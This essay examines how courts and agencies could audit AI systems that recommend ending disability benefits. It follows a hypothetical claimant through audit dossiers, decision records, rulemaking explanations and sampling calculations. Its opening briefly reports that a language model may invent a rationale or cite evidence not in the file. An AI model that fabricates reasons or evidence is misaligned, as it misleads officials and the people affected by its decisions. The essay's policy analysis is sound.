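The four failure modes Caputo lists include a language model inventing a rationale or citing evidence that isn't in the file. Officials should check the model's citations against the record and test whether the factors it names change the result in similar cases.

Reviewers may also approve whatever the system recommends. Caputo would look for officials who approve faster than anyone could read, as the woman's caseworker did. He would also look for officials who never override the system, though override rates alone can mislead. He would require a person to write out reasons for approving the most serious decisions.

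Vendors may resist audits or make it expensive to switch to a competitor. Caputo proposes contracts that provide for audit rights and portable data, and publicly built systems for core government functions. Officials may also hide a political choice inside a technical setting and blame the machine, so he wants agencies to explain those settings in the record. An agency that hides such choices may not explain them honestly, so an auditor should compare the explanation with what the system does.

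### The woman's case with two dossiers

Suppose the woman has a rare illness with no treatment, so she stopped seeing specialists years ago. Of the model's 10,000 recommendations to end a benefit, 40 concern people with this illness.

In the first scenario, the dossier is complete. Independent doctors have decided all 40 cases without seeing the model's recommendations, and they disagree with it in two. That 5% disagreement rate matches the model's overall error rate. The woman's lawyer therefore has little basis for arguing that the model fails on rare illnesses, and the judge presumes that the agency chose and tested the model reasonably.

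But the audit can't rule out that she is one of the two, and contested cases tend to contain more errors than average. Caputo replies that the presumption isn't absolute and that the dossier gives challengers evidence to use. That answers an objection to the system better than an objection to a single decision. Her best argument would be that her own file doesn't contain substantial evidence that she has improved. The presumption shouldn't apply to that argument, because whether one person can work isn't a technical component of the system. The dossier may even help her. If the agency wrote in it that caseworkers read every file, she could rebut that claim with a log of two-minute approvals.

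Now suppose nobody tested the model separately on the illness, and it is wrong in 24 of the 40 cases because it counts the gap in treatment as recovery. These errors barely affect the average, since the error rate for everyone else is 476 in 9,960, or 4.8%. An honest auditor who drew 200 recommendations at random could easily miss the problem, with a $0.996^{200}$ chance, about 45%, of drawing nobody with the illness.

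The performance section of the dossier should break results down by group and kind of case, so her lawyer can point to the missing test. The agency would answer that it can't test for all of the thousands of rare illnesses. That is a fair reason for omitting most of them but not hers, because the agency knew that the model relied on gaps in treatment, and any doctor could have told it that untreatable illnesses cause such gaps.

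Caputo leaves open whether the agency would then lose the presumption altogether or only for people with this illness. Losing all of it over one untested group seems excessive when the remaining tests were good. But if an agency loses it only for that group, it can leave many small groups untested and wait to see who sues. A court could discourage this by making the agency justify its choice of groups before it gets any presumption.

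The remedy matters more to her than the doctrine. If the court merely sent the matter back to the agency, she would have no income while the agency ran its test. The court could instead cancel all 40 terminations at once and forbid the agency to use the model on this illness until it had tested it. This would not affect the other 9,960 recommendations.

### Records of what happened to one file

The dossier mostly describes a system. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want records from which someone can also review a single decision. They divide the life of an automated decision into four stages and twelve steps:

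- *Commissioning*: defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying the system.
- *Model building*: collecting data, preparing it, training the model and testing it.
- *Decision-making*: deploying the system, using it and dealing with the consequences.
- *Investigation*: auditing the process and disclosing the records.

This approach comes from English administrative law, where judges generally review how an official reached a decision rather than its merits. An official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A judge can apply that test to software without understanding its inner workings, by looking at the factors its designers chose, the training data, and the information entered for the case.

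For the woman, the most useful records come from the "use" step. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from the manual. The agency would keep the model's inputs and output, along with what the caseworker saw on her screen. Those records could show that the latest medical report never reached the model, which no system-wide audit would reveal.

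They also warn against keeping every record, because too many can bury the important ones, by accident or on purpose, and detailed logs about sick people are a privacy risk. So the people who design the process should first work out who will need an account of it, then keep records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate to the need and intelligible to those people. This is sensible but hard to do in advance, because a log that looks pointless when the agency buys the system may be the one a claimant later needs.

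Their framework contains no presumption, so an agency gains no legal advantage by keeping good records. A welfare agency that wanted to save money would probably keep them only if a law required it. Caputo's proposal, under which an agency earns deference by having its AI audited, gives the agency a reason to keep them, and the framework's twelve steps would supply the largest missing part of his dossier.

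### Reasons before the agency adopts the model

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, would step in earlier, when an agency makes a tool part of its rules. Even if nobody can follow the calculation inside a model, people made the choices around it and can explain them. She would have the agency publish these choices as part of the draft rule:

- which parts of the decision it automates and which it leaves to people
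- what the tool is supposed to assess
- the measurable outcome that stands in for it
- the facts the tool takes into account
- how a caseworker should combine the output with everything else.

A summary of the training data and the test results would go in the rulemaking record. Trade secrecy wouldn't excuse an agency from explaining the five choices, though the training data would normally stay confidential to protect the people in it. Strandburg rejects a general ban on opaque tools. She thinks a demand for complete explanations might encourage agencies and courts to say that the tools aren't rules and need no explanation.

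Strandburg answers the objection that officials are opaque too by saying that this is why the law makes them give reasons. Caputo distrusts reasons attached to AI outputs, but the two positions are compatible, since an agency can truthfully explain why it chose a certain kind of data even if it can't say what produced one recommendation.

Her best example also exposes a weakness in audits. Researchers trained a model to sort pneumonia patients by risk, and it did very well in tests. They then built a simpler, less accurate model from the same data, read its rules, and found that it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had routinely put these patients in intensive care, so most of them had done well. The complex model had presumably learned the same pattern, and ordinary tests couldn't reveal this because the test data came from the same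 hospitals.

The disability agency could make the same mistake even with a dossier that looks complete. If past caseworkers, like the model, read gaps in treatment as recovery, the model would score well when tested against their decisions, even in a separate test on cases of the woman's illness.

Under Strandburg's approach, the agency would have listed the facts the model uses, including gaps in treatment, before stopping anyone's benefit. A patients' group could then have objected simply by sending a letter. The list wouldn't show how much weight the model gives a gap or which other facts it considers in combination with one, and Strandburg accepts that nothing quite replaces being able to read the rule. Small groups may also struggle to follow the technical record, so she suggests that they share data scientists.

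### Whether the audits would become paperwork

Caputo, a harsh critic of procedure, complains that the government needed three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number in an air-pollution standard. He admits that it is odd to answer this with more procedure, and says his proposal works only if the cost of audits grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If the two grow at the same rate, he writes, the dossier is just "another sediment layer".

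He has grounds for hope about volume. To estimate an error rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 456 \text{ files}$$

That sample size barely changes whether the model handles 100,000 files or ten million, but it grows with complexity. If the auditor wants equally precise results for each of 50 medical conditions, the audit needs about 23,000 files. Equally precise results for five age groups within each condition would require about 114,000. The auditor would have to repeat at least some of this work after each material change to the model.

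Caputo also relies on the idea that checking an answer generally takes less work than producing it. This is true of a sum or a citation but doubtful for a disability decision, because a doctor who checks one properly has to read the file and form her own view, which takes about as long as deciding the case. He suggests that AI systems could eventually check other AI systems in every case at little cost, but acknowledges that they may introduce errors of their own. An AI checker trained on the same old decisions as the disability model could easily approve that model's mistakes about gaps in treatment.

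Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose a cheaper safeguard for audits. They would require agencies to have people decide a random set of cases manually, and to compare the results with the machine's. The agency couldn't choose flattering cases, and the comparison would continue for as long as the system runs. It would also keep some caseworkers in practice at deciding without a recommendation. The manual decisions may also be wrong. A random set of 500 cases would include only about two people with the woman's illness, so the agency would still need separate tests for groups like hers.

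### Who writes the audit standard

An agency's political superiors could also weaken the presumption by writing a standard that their preferred system is sure to pass. Suppose an administration that wants to spend less on disability benefits sets a strict limit on how often benefits are wrongly continued, but no limit on how often they are wrongly ended. A model that ended benefits in every doubtful case would pass the audit, and the courts would presume it reasonable.

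Even people acting in good faith have to choose what to measure. Cobbe and colleagues recall the dispute over a criminal risk score used in the United States. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black people were more than twice as likely as white people to have received a medium or high score. The developers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice a score can't be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates, so whoever writes the audit standard decides which kind of unfairness an agency may ignore.

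Caputo says that courts and Congress would keep the final authority to define an audit, but he would also let Congress pass the task to a body inside the executive branch, such as OMB, which works for the president. An independent commission might once have been the obvious alternative, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. The Court made an exception only for the Federal Reserve.

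The GAO is better placed because it answers to Congress, but the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Treating a GAO report as evidence in court should be consistent with that rule, but legally requiring an agency to obtain a GAO certificate before it can act might violate it. Congress could reduce the problem by writing the essential measures into a statute, including a limit on benefits wrongly ended, and leaving only the test methods to others.

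### Whether courts could grant the presumption themselves

Courts could adopt part of the proposal now. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, they already check whether an agency considered the important aspects of a problem, and a good audit is evidence that it did. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the same test to agencies' use of machine learning. Strandburg thinks courts could interpret existing notice and record-keeping duties to cover the explanations she proposes.

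Requiring a dossier is harder because the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978) that judges generally can't impose rulemaking procedures beyond those in the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), it applied that principle to agencies that change their interpretation of a rule. Caputo replies that his trigger adds no new procedure when an update really changes the standard, because the Act already requires a process for amending rules. That reply covers only those updates, so it doesn't give a judge the power to demand a change log, stress tests or notice of smaller changes.

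A binding presumption also needs a firmer basis than a judge's view that audits are useful. *Loper Bright* rested on the text of the Act, and a court that invented a new form of deference two years later would invite the same objection. Caputo partly anticipates this by describing the audit requirements as "specified in law" and saying that a statutory basis would let courts enforce the dossier.

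The Social Security statute sets the substantial-evidence standard. Unless Congress amends it, a judge in the woman's case could use the audit to decide how much weight to give the model's recommendation as evidence, but couldn't accept a passed audit in place of evidence about her health. An amendment could also settle questions that Caputo leaves open, including whose verification counts and what an agency loses when a test is missing.
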